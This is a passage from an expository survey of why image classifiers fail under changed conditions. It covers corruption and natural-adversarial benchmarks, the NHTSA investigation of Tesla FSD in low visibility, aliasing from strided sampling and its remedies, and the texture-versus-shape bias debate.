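ImageNet-C does not reward a network for recognising that an image is too poor to judge. In a car, recognising this can matter more than labelling the image correctly. On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the suspected problem as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to such conditions. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

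On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded this preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Its opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes the suspected fault more narrowly: when visibility drops, the part of FSD that should detect degraded performance doesn't detect it or warn the driver appropriately.

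The investigation is open and has not established that the cars are defective. The suspected fault is more like a failure to abstain than a wrong label, and it could arise with any network design. The case still shows why a high score on foggy test images would not be enough for a car, which also has to detect when its view is no longer clear.

### ImageNet-A

A photograph can also defeat a classifier without any fog or noise. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected such photographs in a dataset called ImageNet-A. "Adversarial" here refers to how they selected the images, since nobody altered the pixels. They proceeded as follows:

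1. They chose 200 ImageNet classes for which a mistake would be glaring, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, and downloaded photographs that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had labelled.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted it if any crop got the right label, or if either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of each kind of mistake, so that a few common confusions would not dominate.
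4. They picked out by hand the clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" introduced ImageNet-A, a dataset of 7,500 photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. For dragonflies, the search started with 81,413 photographs. Keeping only those the networks misclassified left 8,925, limiting repeated mistakes left 1,452, and 80 of those were chosen. The paper estimates that the graduate students who checked the images would label about 90% correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 labeled 2.17% correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

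The selection explains most of that drop. Only about 11% of the dragonfly photographs passed the networks' filter, and users may have mislabeled some of those, so accuracy on ImageNet-A is a poor measure of how often a ResNet-50 fails on photographs in general. The failures of other networks on the same images are more informative. DenseNet-121 scored about 2% and ResNet-152 6.1%. DeiT-small, a vision transformer, scored 19.0%, so it still misclassified about four in five photographs that had been selected because a convolutional network got them wrong. Its higher score is weak evidence against convolution, because the filter had removed images that a ResNet-50 could classify, and Res2Net-50, a convolutional network of similar size, reached 14.6%.

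Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described several types of failure. Networks applied some labels too broadly, for example labelling metal objects as sundials and thin radiating lines as harvestmen, a spider-like animal. They relied too heavily on colour and texture. They also associated objects with their usual surroundings, such as nails with wood, shovels with snow, and capuchin monkeys with leafy branches. In pictures of an alligator swimming, the label jumped between unrelated classes from frame to frame, and other images of the swimming alligator were labelled as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These observations come from people who had seen many errors, and heatmaps of the image regions behind some predictions support them. They suggest causes but don't measure how much each contributes.

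### ObjectNet

*ObjectNet* tests two suspected causes, pose and background, more directly. Photographs on the web tend to show chairs upright and in rooms where chairs belong, so a network can learn these regularities along with the chair. To break them, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph objects in their own homes, following randomly assigned instructions on how to turn each object, where to put it and what angle to photograph it from. The dataset contains 50,000 images of 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet.

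On those shared classes, ImageNet-trained networks from AlexNet to the much newer PNASNet-5 Large showed a 40–45% drop in performance. Newer networks did better on ObjectNet too, but the gap remained large. Barbu and colleagues forbid training on the dataset and put a one-pixel red border around every image so that others can spot copies that have leaked into a training set.

Part of the gap may come from how the test was run. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticises the test for applying classifiers to cluttered scenes with several objects instead of to the labelled object alone. A network that answers "table" for a picture of a teapot on a table hasn't necessarily failed to recognise the teapot. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), Borji found that performance recovered substantially when networks classified the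 object in isolation, and attributed much of the drop to biased backgrounds. But cropping removes other objects as well as the background, so the recovery fits both explanations.

### Why changed conditions cause errors

If shovels nearly always appear with snow in the training images, using snow as a cue lowers the loss almost as much as using the shovel's shape. Training therefore favours using both cues, and the network makes mistakes when a shovel appears without snow or snow appears without a shovel. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) changed only the background and showed that reliance on it is common but not inevitable. Replacing the background with plain grey made most networks less accurate but improved the strongest ones, and rotating the background behind an upright object reduced accuracy only in the weaker ones.

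Zimmerli and colleagues ran a similar test by pasting 2,055 cut-out objects onto new backgrounds. On a plain black background, ResNet-50 lost 18.3% of its correct answers. ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on over ten times as many images, lost 24.3%. This is hard to explain if convolution causes the reliance on background.

Many filters respond to small differences between neighbouring pixels, which noise can hide. Suppose an edge separates pixels of brightness 100 and 110. If every pixel has random noise with a typical size of 20, the difference of 10 across the edge has noise of about 28, because the independent errors of the two pixels combine. Averaging over 64 pairs of pixels along the edge reduces the noise to about 3.5, and the edge is visible again. A network that uses larger structures should therefore tolerate noise better.

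Hendrycks and Dietterich found some support for this in multigrid networks, which process coarse and fine versions of the image side by side in every layer. These networks had an mCE of 73.3%, against 76.7% for ResNet-50, despite a slightly higher error on clean images. Their advantage was most noticeable on noise. Multigrid networks are also convolutional, so the improvement came from arranging the convolutions differently. Adding images with artificially altered textures to the training data also helped, lowering ResNet-50's mCE to 69.3%.

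**Fixed image statistics.** ResNets use batch normalisation, a step that rescales each feature map by its average and spread. During training, the network records typical values for both, and afterwards it applies them to every new image. If a feature averaged 10 in training with a spread of 2, a response of 12 becomes (12 − 10)/2 = 1. Suppose fog weakens the response to 6. It now becomes −2, which ReLU turns into zero, and the later layers receive no sign of the feature at all. (The example leaves out a further learned adjustment.)

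It is less clear how much this contributes to the errors. VGG-19, an older convolutional network, had an mCE of 88.9% without batch normalisation and 81.6% with it, so the step did more good than harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich also evened out the contrast within each image before passing it to a ResNet-50, and briefly retrained the network on such images. Its mCE fell from 76.7% to 74.5%. This suggests that either unusual contrast explains only a small part of the problem or the correction removes only a small part of it.

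### More training data

If the training images are to blame, as the data claim holds, more varied ones should improve accuracy. When the architecture was kept as ResNet-50, the gains on ImageNet-A were modest. Hendrycks and colleagues raised accuracy from 2.17% to 11.41% by first training the network on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images. Training on 80% of ImageNet-A itself did not clearly improve accuracy on the other 20%, which stayed below 2%. A ResNet-152 with Res2Net building blocks, which is still a convolutional network, reached 22.4% without the extra images.

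Zimmerli and colleagues looked for a general trend across 36 existing networks, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to about 22 billion images. They used six types of test:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness;
- semi-transparent circles and similar patterns laid over the image;
- a more adjustable set of overlaid polygons;
- objects pasted onto new backgrounds;
- ImageNet-C;
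- ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

They call all six types "attacks", although none optimises a perturbation against a particular network. For each network, they averaged the drop in accuracy over the six types, then fitted a line to these averages against the logarithm of the number of training images. A tenfold increase in training images was associated with a drop 3.2 percentage points smaller, and a tenfold increase in parameters (learned weights) with one 13.4 points smaller.

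The two effects overlap because larger networks usually train on larger datasets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, they obtained

average loss (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters).

By this estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would reduce the loss by only about 2 points. The estimate depends on how well the two effects can be separated using data from 36 very different networks, and one closer comparison suggests that it is too low. The comparison uses two versions of a CLIP transformer, a network trained to match images with captions. They share an architecture but learned from 400 million and 2.5 billion images collected by the same method. Their average losses were 27.1% and 24.3%, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in images, which is close to the simpler estimate. This is only one pair, but the two networks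 are the same size.

The kind of data mattered as well. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest average loss, 10.3%. SigLIP networks trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it. Adding data also helped much more on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large collections include plenty of paintings and sketches but few images with noise, blur or fog.

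Targeted training had a much larger effect than sheer volume. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 for three passes over ImageNet with a faint pattern of polygons over half the images. They then tested it on ten easily distinguished classes behind a denser and more opaque pattern:

| | Accuracy without pattern | Accuracy behind the densest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 26.2% |
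| Retrained ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 87.2% |
| Average of six people | 100% | 93.3% |

The architecture was the same before and after, so it can't have caused the ordinary network's failure. But the network's learning was fairly narrow. It handled new shapes, sizes and rotations of the pattern but did worse with new colours. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe a similar limit in earlier work, where training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types.

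### LAION-C

A network may score well on ImageNet-C only because its training data included blurred and noisy images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that this is now likely, because training sets drawn from the web probably include every realistic corruption. They searched LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million images, and easily found pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C. This contradicts the suggestion by Zimmerli and colleagues that such images are rare in training data, though a search can't show how common they are.

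Li, Klein and colleagues therefore designed six distortions strange enough to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other photographs. The others redraw it in bent vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways as in a digital glitch, lighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern, cover it with geometric shapes, or cover it with small "stickers" cut from other photographs. Each distortion has five intensities. The test has 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

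They tested 58 vision networks and 19 people. The participants sat in a dark cabin, saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a class, with a bonus for good performance. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the five intensities:

| Distortion | Best person | EVA-G (transformer) | ConvNeXt-XXL (convolutional) | ResNet-50 (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.0% | 28.0% |
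| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 53.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% |
| Glitch | 78.7% | 70.8% | 71.8% | 20.8% |
| Checkerboard | 63.4% | 97.2% | 77.4% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 52.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 53.4% | 20.8% | 7.0% |
| Average | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.8% | 19.9% |

ConvNeXt-XXL did better than the average participant, who scored 47.0%, and almost as well as the best. Li, Klein and colleagues conclude that the best networks now match or outperform people on unfamiliar distortions, whereas a few years earlier people were far ahead. This isn't true of every distortion, since people remained more accurate than networks on images obscured by the polygon patterns of Zimmerli and colleagues.

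High scores on LAION-C also don't necessarily mean that a network recognises objects as people do. The stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object, depending on the intensity, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that networks use what remains of the background. Doing so can raise accuracy on LAION-C but lower it on ObjectNet, where the background is random. Networks and people also tended to make mistakes on different images.

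The gap between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-XXL is as large as many gaps that researchers attribute to architecture, yet both networks are convolutional. ConvNeXt-XXL is far larger and was pretrained on web images, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and data. But EfficientNet-B3, another convolutional network, scored 33.2% after training on ImageNet alone. ResNet-50 was trained on the same source of images and scored 13 points lower, although the two networks' training recipes also differed.

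## Small shifts: moving the image by one pixel

Turning a camera by a tiny angle moves the picture sideways by about a pixel. No person would notice the shift, but it can change a network's label. Researchers have traced the cause to particular operations inside the network, and this is the clearest mechanism behind the view that such failures are inherent to the architecture.

### Where the symmetry breaks

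If a cat moves one pixel to the right, the filter that responded to its ear gives the same response one place further right. The whole feature map moves with the image, apart from some effects at the edges. This property is called translation equivariance. ReLU preserves equivariance because it treats each value separately. Global average pooling then discards position, which turns equivariance into invariance.

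Stride breaks this chain. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates the problem with a row of eight pixels. Max pooling with a width of 2 and a stride of 2 keeps the larger value of each successive pair:

| Input | Output | Average of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the pixels have moved one place to the left, and the one that dropped off has reappeared at the right end. The new output is not a shifted copy of the old one. Its average has doubled, so global average pooling can't remove the difference.

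With a stride of one, taking the maximum over the original row gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and shifting the input only shifts these values. The problem arises from keeping only every second value. Starting from the first gives 0, 1, 0, 1, and starting from the second gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Shifting the input by two places would not cause this problem, because the output would become 1, 0, 1, 0, which has the same average as 0, 1, 0, 1.

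Each additional layer with a stride of two doubles the distance between harmless shifts. With ResNet's total stride of 32, only about one shift in 1,024 (32 × 32) is certain to leave the output unchanged. Azulay and Weiss give a figure of one in 3,600 for InceptionResNetV2, whose strides multiply to 60. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports the same periodic pattern in networks of the older VGG design, where accuracy recovers whenever the shift is a multiple of the pooling step, even with global average pooling.

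### Aliasing

The sampling theorem requires a signal to be sampled at least twice as often as its fastest variation repeats. With fewer samples, a fast pattern appears as a slower one, which is called aliasing. Wheels in films seem to spin backwards, for example, when there are too few frames per second.

Splitting the signal in Zhang's example, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, into three parts shows how aliasing occurs. The parts are a constant 0.75, a slow wave (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, repeated), and a rapid alternation between −0.25 and 0.25. Keeping every second value leaves only the −0.25s or only the 0.25s of the alternation, so it becomes a constant and changes the average from 0.75 to 0.5 or 1.

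Azulay and Weiss proved that the average stays the same under any shift if the retained values are dense enough to reconstruct the discarded ones. So stride does harm only when the feature maps contain detail too fine for the retained values to capture. A network could in principle learn filters smooth enough to avoid the problem, so whether the flaw appears also depends on training.

### How often the label changes

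Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on six pretrained networks from Keras and PyTorch, using 1,000 ImageNet images and four kinds of one-pixel change. In the first, they cropped a random square from the photograph, resized it for the network, and then repeated this with the square shifted one pixel diagonally. In the second, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at a random position on a black background, and moved it by one pixel. Of the other two, one filled the background with colours continued from the photograph, and the other enlarged the shrunken photograph by one pixel instead of moving it.

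They did not search for a harmful shift. They made one fixed change to each image and counted how often the top label changed:

| Network | Library | Shifted square | Shrunken image on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

The headline figure of about 30% therefore applies to small pictures on an artificial background. For ordinary crops, the rate was between 5% and 14%. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so the gap between 14% and 6.1% must come from training or software details.

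Networks change their labels more often on shrunken pictures because of what Azulay and Weiss call photographer's bias. For example, nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet appear as centred close-ups of the face. Random cropping during training produces many slightly shifted close-ups but hardly ever a small terrier in a corner, so the network learns invariance mainly for close-ups. When Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded picture, the newer networks changed their label about 10% of the time near full size and about 30% of the time at 100 pixels. Among ordinary crops, the rate was close to zero for images that closely resembled training images and approached 30% for those that resembled them least.

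The network's design allows the failure, and training hides it on images that resemble the training data. A small experiment shows that the design is the more basic problem. Azulay and Weiss trained two networks similar to AlexNet on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy, but the one without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for picture sizes that were not in its training data. Removing all subsampling takes too much computation for large images, because each layer would have to compute full-size maps.

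### Blurring before discarding

The standard remedy in signal processing is to smooth a signal before discarding samples. Zhang applied this to pooling in three steps: take the maximum at every position, blur the result with a small fixed filter, then keep every second value. Zhang modified convolutions with a stride of two in the same way. In the eight-pixel example, blurring with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ changes the two outputs to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. They still differ, but both now average 0.75.

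An ordinary ResNet-50 gave two shifted copies of the same ImageNet photograph the same label 89.2% of the time. The strongest blur Zhang tried on ImageNet raised this to 91.3%. Although blurring removes information, accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%. Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 76.4% to 73.4%.

A test on CIFAR-10 compares changing the design with changing the training. Zhang measured how often a VGG network gave the same label to two shifted copies of an image, using cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge return at the opposite one:

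| | Trained without shifted images | Trained with shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| With the strongest blur | 98.1% | 98.8% |

Training on shifted images removed most of the inconsistency, but blurring alone removed more. When Zhang let training adjust the blur filters instead of keeping them fixed, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% with one filter size, because the training loss has no term that rewards consistency.

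Blurring only partly solves the problem. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on shrunken pictures, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the activation functions, which can bring back fine detail after the blur has removed it. Suppose blurring and thinning out leave the values 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of an object and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the next position. Both sets add up to 8, as they should. If the next layer subtracts 5 from each value and applies ReLU, the first set adds up to 0 and the second to 1.

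### Networks with a guarantee

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) introduced adaptive polyphase sampling, which avoids this problem without blurring. A stride of two in both directions divides a feature map into four interleaved grids. An ordinary network always keeps the first, while adaptive polyphase sampling keeps whichever has the largest overall values. Zhang's row has two candidate grids, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, and the method picks the second no matter how far the input has moved. This works for cyclic shifts by whole pixels, but moving a real camera usually shifts the image by a fraction of a pixel, which changes the values on every grid.

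To cover fractional shifts as well, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, removed aliasing from every layer of ConvNeXt. Most of the work went into the activation function. ReLU and similar functions can create arbitrarily fine detail, and no fixed sampling rate is enough to record it. A quadratic function can at most double the highest frequency, because squaring a wave yields a constant and a wave that oscillates twice as fast. The new activation therefore works as follows:

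1. Insert extra values between the existing ones by interpolation, to make room for higher frequencies.
2. Apply a quadratic function whose coefficients the network learns.
3. Filter out the frequencies that are too high for the original grid.
4. Return to the original grid.

They also filtered the maps before each stride, and changed a normalisation step to rescale the whole layer by one number instead of each position by its own. The resulting network is provably invariant to cyclic shifts of any size, including fractions of a pixel. In their tests, random shifts never changed the label it gave an image, while the baseline ConvNeXt gave the same label for 94.8% of images under whole-pixel shifts and 92.0% under half-pixel shifts. Accuracy fell from 82.12% to 81.04%, and training took 418 hours instead of 84. Invariance to cyclic shifts can also make a network more vulnerable to adversarial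 perturbations.

Michaeli and colleagues then tested their networks on the damaged images of ImageNet-C. As the damage increased, the other networks lost more of their correct answers to the worst fractional shift, from 5% up to as much as 23%. Those networks had learned their invariance from ordinary photographs, and it weakened on unfamiliar ones. The alias-free network lost none to these shifts, because its invariance doesn't depend on what the image shows.

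### Realistic shifts

The guarantee holds only for cyclic shifts, and cameras don't produce those. When a camera turns, a column of pixels leaves the picture on one side and a new column enters on the other. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) reproduced this by moving a 224×224 window across a 256×256 image. It used 1,000 ImageNet photographs chosen so that the whole object stays inside the window at every position.

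Their main measure is adversarial robustness, the share of images for which no permitted shift changes the output. With a one-pixel limit, the output must stay the same at all eight neighbouring positions. They applied this measure to the predicted class and to the nearest neighbour. For the nearest neighbour, they used the network's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether a shift led to a different picture.

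| Network | Accuracy | Same class | Same nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | 76.3% | not reported | 37.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 89.8% | 59.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 94.4% | 65.6% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt-T | 74.9% | 97.3% | 89.8% |

The nearest-neighbour test is much stricter, because two pictures of the same kind of dog may be almost equally similar to a third. A changed nearest neighbour matters to anyone who uses the features for another task, although it is not a misclassification. The class figures are worst cases. A single random one-pixel shift changed the label for 5.5% of images with ResNet-50, 2.4% with DINOv2 and about 1% with the alias-free network.

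The two small ConvNeXts provide the closest comparison, since Michaeli and colleagues followed ConvNeXt's training recipe. Removing aliasing cut the share of images with an unstable class from 10.2% to 2.7%, and the share with an unstable neighbour from 40.8% to 10.2%. About three quarters of the failures disappeared in both tests, so aliasing seems to cause most of them in this design. But the alias-free network was 3.4 percentage points less accurate on these photographs, a larger loss than in its designers' own test.

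Huge training sets helped less. OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned images, gave the same label after the shift for 85.4% of images, slightly fewer than ResNet-50. DINOv2 was more stable, but no more so than ConvNeXt-L, which was trained only on ImageNet.

Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that doesn't change the network. A fixed formula scores every 140×140 square in the image, and only the square with the highest score, which must also outscore its eight neighbours, goes to the classifier. After a one-pixel shift, the same square is usually still in the image, one pixel over and with the same score, so the classifier receives exactly the same pixels. The formula doesn't have to find the object, and one version multiplies the pixels by fixed random numbers and processes the total further.

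The method fails only if the winning square leaves the picture or a better one enters. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere in an image of n×n pixels, the chance that some shift of up to Δ pixels changes the output of a classifier given k×k squares is at most

1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) ÷ (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

For n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this gives 1 − (83/87)², or 9%, so at least 91% of images are safe. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the guaranteed share drops to 42%.

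Without retraining the network or removing any strides, crop selection raised DINOv2's class robustness to one-pixel shifts from 93.5% to almost 99%, and its nearest-neighbour robustness from 62.4% to about 95%. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to about 82.5% because the classifier received less of the picture. ConvNeXt-T's accuracy fell further, from 78.3% to about 73%. Larger square crops would preserve more accuracy but weaken the guarantee, and the method handles only whole-pixel shifts.

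### Patches are strides too

Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer doesn't by itself remove the sensitivity to small shifts. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that turning patches of 16×16 pixels into vectors is mathematically a convolution with a stride of 16. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Shifman and Weiss saw the effect in DINOv2, whose confidence in the right answer rose and fell regularly as they moved the window.

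Hu, Shi and colleagues (2022) compared convolution and attention more directly in *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* by placing each in the same overall architecture, with nearly the same training. They moved images by up to 64 pixels and recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same. The convolutional versions were generally more consistent, and the version with global attention was the least consistent, although one form of local attention came close to convolution. All the versions shrink their feature maps with strides, so the comparison isolates the effect of the operation used between the strides.

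Newer systems that answer questions about images are also sensitive to shifts. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate, 17%, for the small model Qwen3-VL-2B, and reports that larger models were more accurate but no more stable. Shifts corrected wrong answers almost as often as they spoiled right ones (618 times against 694), which suggests that many of these answers were borderline. These figures are weaker evidence about image networks than those of Shifman and Weiss, because both studies used cyclic shifts, which move the strip pushed off one edge of the picture to the opposite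 edge, and because the language model may add instability of its own.

The same repair works in transformers. Michaeli and Soudry started from XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares feature channels across the whole image instead of comparing patches. To compare two channels, it multiplies their values position by position and adds up the products. If both channels move together, the total stays the same. For example, 1, 2, 0 and 3, 1, 0 give 5, and so do the shifted versions 0, 1, 2 and 0, 3, 1. They then removed aliasing from the patch stage, the activations and the normalisation, much as in the convolutional version. Under random whole-pixel cyclic shifts, the share of images that kept their predicted label rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, while accuracy barely changed, from 82.0% to 81.8%. The network was also more robust to realistic shifts than the other transformers they tested. So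 the flaw is architectural, but it lies in coarse sampling, which both designs use to save computation. Avoiding it still makes training much slower, with the alias-free transformer taking 487 hours against 69 for the original.

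## Texture and shape: the cat with an elephant's skin

Before 2018, a common account of convolutional networks held that early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers recognise the whole object by its shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) challenged this account with a picture of a cat with elephant skin in place of its fur. A ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan. People shown such pictures mostly went by shape. Many researchers came to see a preference for texture as inherent to convolutional networks, but the experiment that made this claim famous also contained evidence against it.

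### The cue-conflict experiment

To make such pictures, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which gives the content of one image the surface appearance of another. The method runs both images through a trained convolutional network, then adjusts the pixels of a third image until it meets two targets. Its deep feature maps must resemble those of the cat photograph position by position, which keeps the outlines in place. It must also match the elephant skin in its Gram matrices, whose entries are

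G(i, j) = sum over all positions p of Fᵢ(p) × Fⱼ(p),

where Fᵢ(p) is the value of feature map i at position p. Suppose a map that responds to wrinkles has the values 2, 0, 1, 0 at four positions, and one that responds to grey has 3, 0, 1, 0. Their entry is 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. Shuffling the positions of both maps in the same way still gives 7, so the matrix records that wrinkles and grey occur together but not where.

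Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. For objects without a distinctive surface, the texture picture showed many of them together, such as bottles side by side. All four networks in the study classified every one of these source images correctly. The researchers combined the two sets into 1,280 pictures and showed them to ten people, each picture for a fraction of a second. After each picture, the participants clicked on one of 16 icons.

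The resulting score, called shape bias, is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The score ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and there can be many of these. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that their own ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of the pictures and the texture in 48.4%. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 ÷ 60.1, or 19.5%, which leaves out the 40% of pictures in which it named neither. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a network could get a high score by recognising a few shapes and answering nonsense the rest of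 the time.

Geirhos and colleagues then redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. Its shape bias was 81%. The architecture was unchanged, so they concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". ImageNet may not be special, because a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, had a similar texture bias.

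The network trained only on stylised images was 60.2% accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for the network trained on ordinary photographs. Training on both sets and then further on ordinary photographs alone brought accuracy to 76.7%. A strong shape bias was not enough to make a network robust, since the network trained only on stylised images did slightly worse on ImageNet-C than the one trained on ordinary photographs.

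### Recognition from small patches

Training does little to make a network learn whole shapes if small details already identify most objects. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images from small details alone. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that no feature could depend on more than a small square of the image. The resulting network, called a BagNet, computes class scores for each square separately and averages them over the image. It has no information about how the squares fit together, so a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle does.

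A BagNet using squares of 33×33 pixels, each about 2% of the image, had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17×17 pixels, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%. Some of the details that the BagNets used were not part of the object. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

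BagNets show that local evidence is enough for most of ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks rely on it alone. Brendel and Bethge also have some evidence about ordinary networks. When they scrambled images with a method that preserves Gram matrices but destroys the overall layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered separate parts of an image, one at a time and then together. In VGG-16, the effects of covering parts more than about 30 pixels apart simply added up, as they would in a BagNet. The effects interacted more in deeper networks.

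### Augmentation against architecture

Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of small S's. Both cues are letters, so neither is inherently easier. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

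They then looked for the cause of texture bias in ordinary ImageNet training, starting with random cropping. The usual recipe trains on crops that can be as small as 8% of the photograph, and a crop that small may show plenty of fur but no outline. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Other changes to the training images had a larger combined effect:

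| ResNet-50, changes added one after another | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| These changes applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% when local attention replaced every convolutional layer, under the same training settings. If convolution caused the texture bias, replacing it should have increased the shape bias.

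Ordinary networks also contain more information about shape than their classifications show. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last feature maps of a ResNet-50 to identify the shape category of the conflict pictures. It was right 66.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The network's own classification layer had learned from photographs in which texture was a good guide to the class, and it made little use of the shape information.

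### Three objections to cue conflict

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflict pictures put the networks at an unfair disadvantage and that the response screen made the human results look better than they should have.

They first object that style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline along with texture, so a network that labels a boat with chair texture "chair" may have recognised parts of chairs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people have trouble identifying these textures too. They asked 88 participants to name the shape or the texture and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures.

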